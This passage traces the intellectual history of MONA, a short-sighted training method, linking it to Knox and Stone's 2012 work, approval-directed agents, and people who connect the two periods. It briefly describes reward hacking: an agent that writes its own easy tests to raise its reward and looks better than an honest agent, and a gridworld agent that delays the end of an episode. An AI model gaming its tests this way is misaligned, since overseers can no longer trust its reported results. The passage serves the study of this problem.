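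The positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in 2012 gave them a reason for short-sighted learning that is closer to MONA's. In the camera gridworld, a far-sighted agent similarly gets more reward by delaying the end of the episode. In both cases the fault is in the reward, not in how well the algorithm maximises it.

However, Knox and Stone's remedy, making the task continuing, wouldn't help with the agent that writes its own easy tests, because those tests would keep increasing its reward. That agent also appears to do better than an honest one, so a developer might not notice a problem.

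Farquhar and colleagues seem to have used the older work mainly to support MONA, since its central idea has another source. They say that Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents had a similar conceptual aim, which they set out to formalise and test. They cite Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, COACH and the work on learning advantages from preferences as evidence that human feedback contains foresight and that short-sighted learners can use it. They call these findings complementary and note that none of that work focused on reward hacking.

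Several people connect the two periods. Knox commented on a draft of the MONA paper. Rohin Shah, its senior author, defended myopic training against Ngo in 2020, and the paper thanks Ngo for conversations about how myopia can fail.

MONA therefore reintroduced the older division of labour, in which the person rather than the algorithm looks ahead, but for a new reason and mostly by a different method. Short-sighted training had never fully disappeared, because developers were still training chatbots on single replies. MONA's proposal matters most for agents that act over many steps, where developers had begun to credit earlier steps based on the final result.
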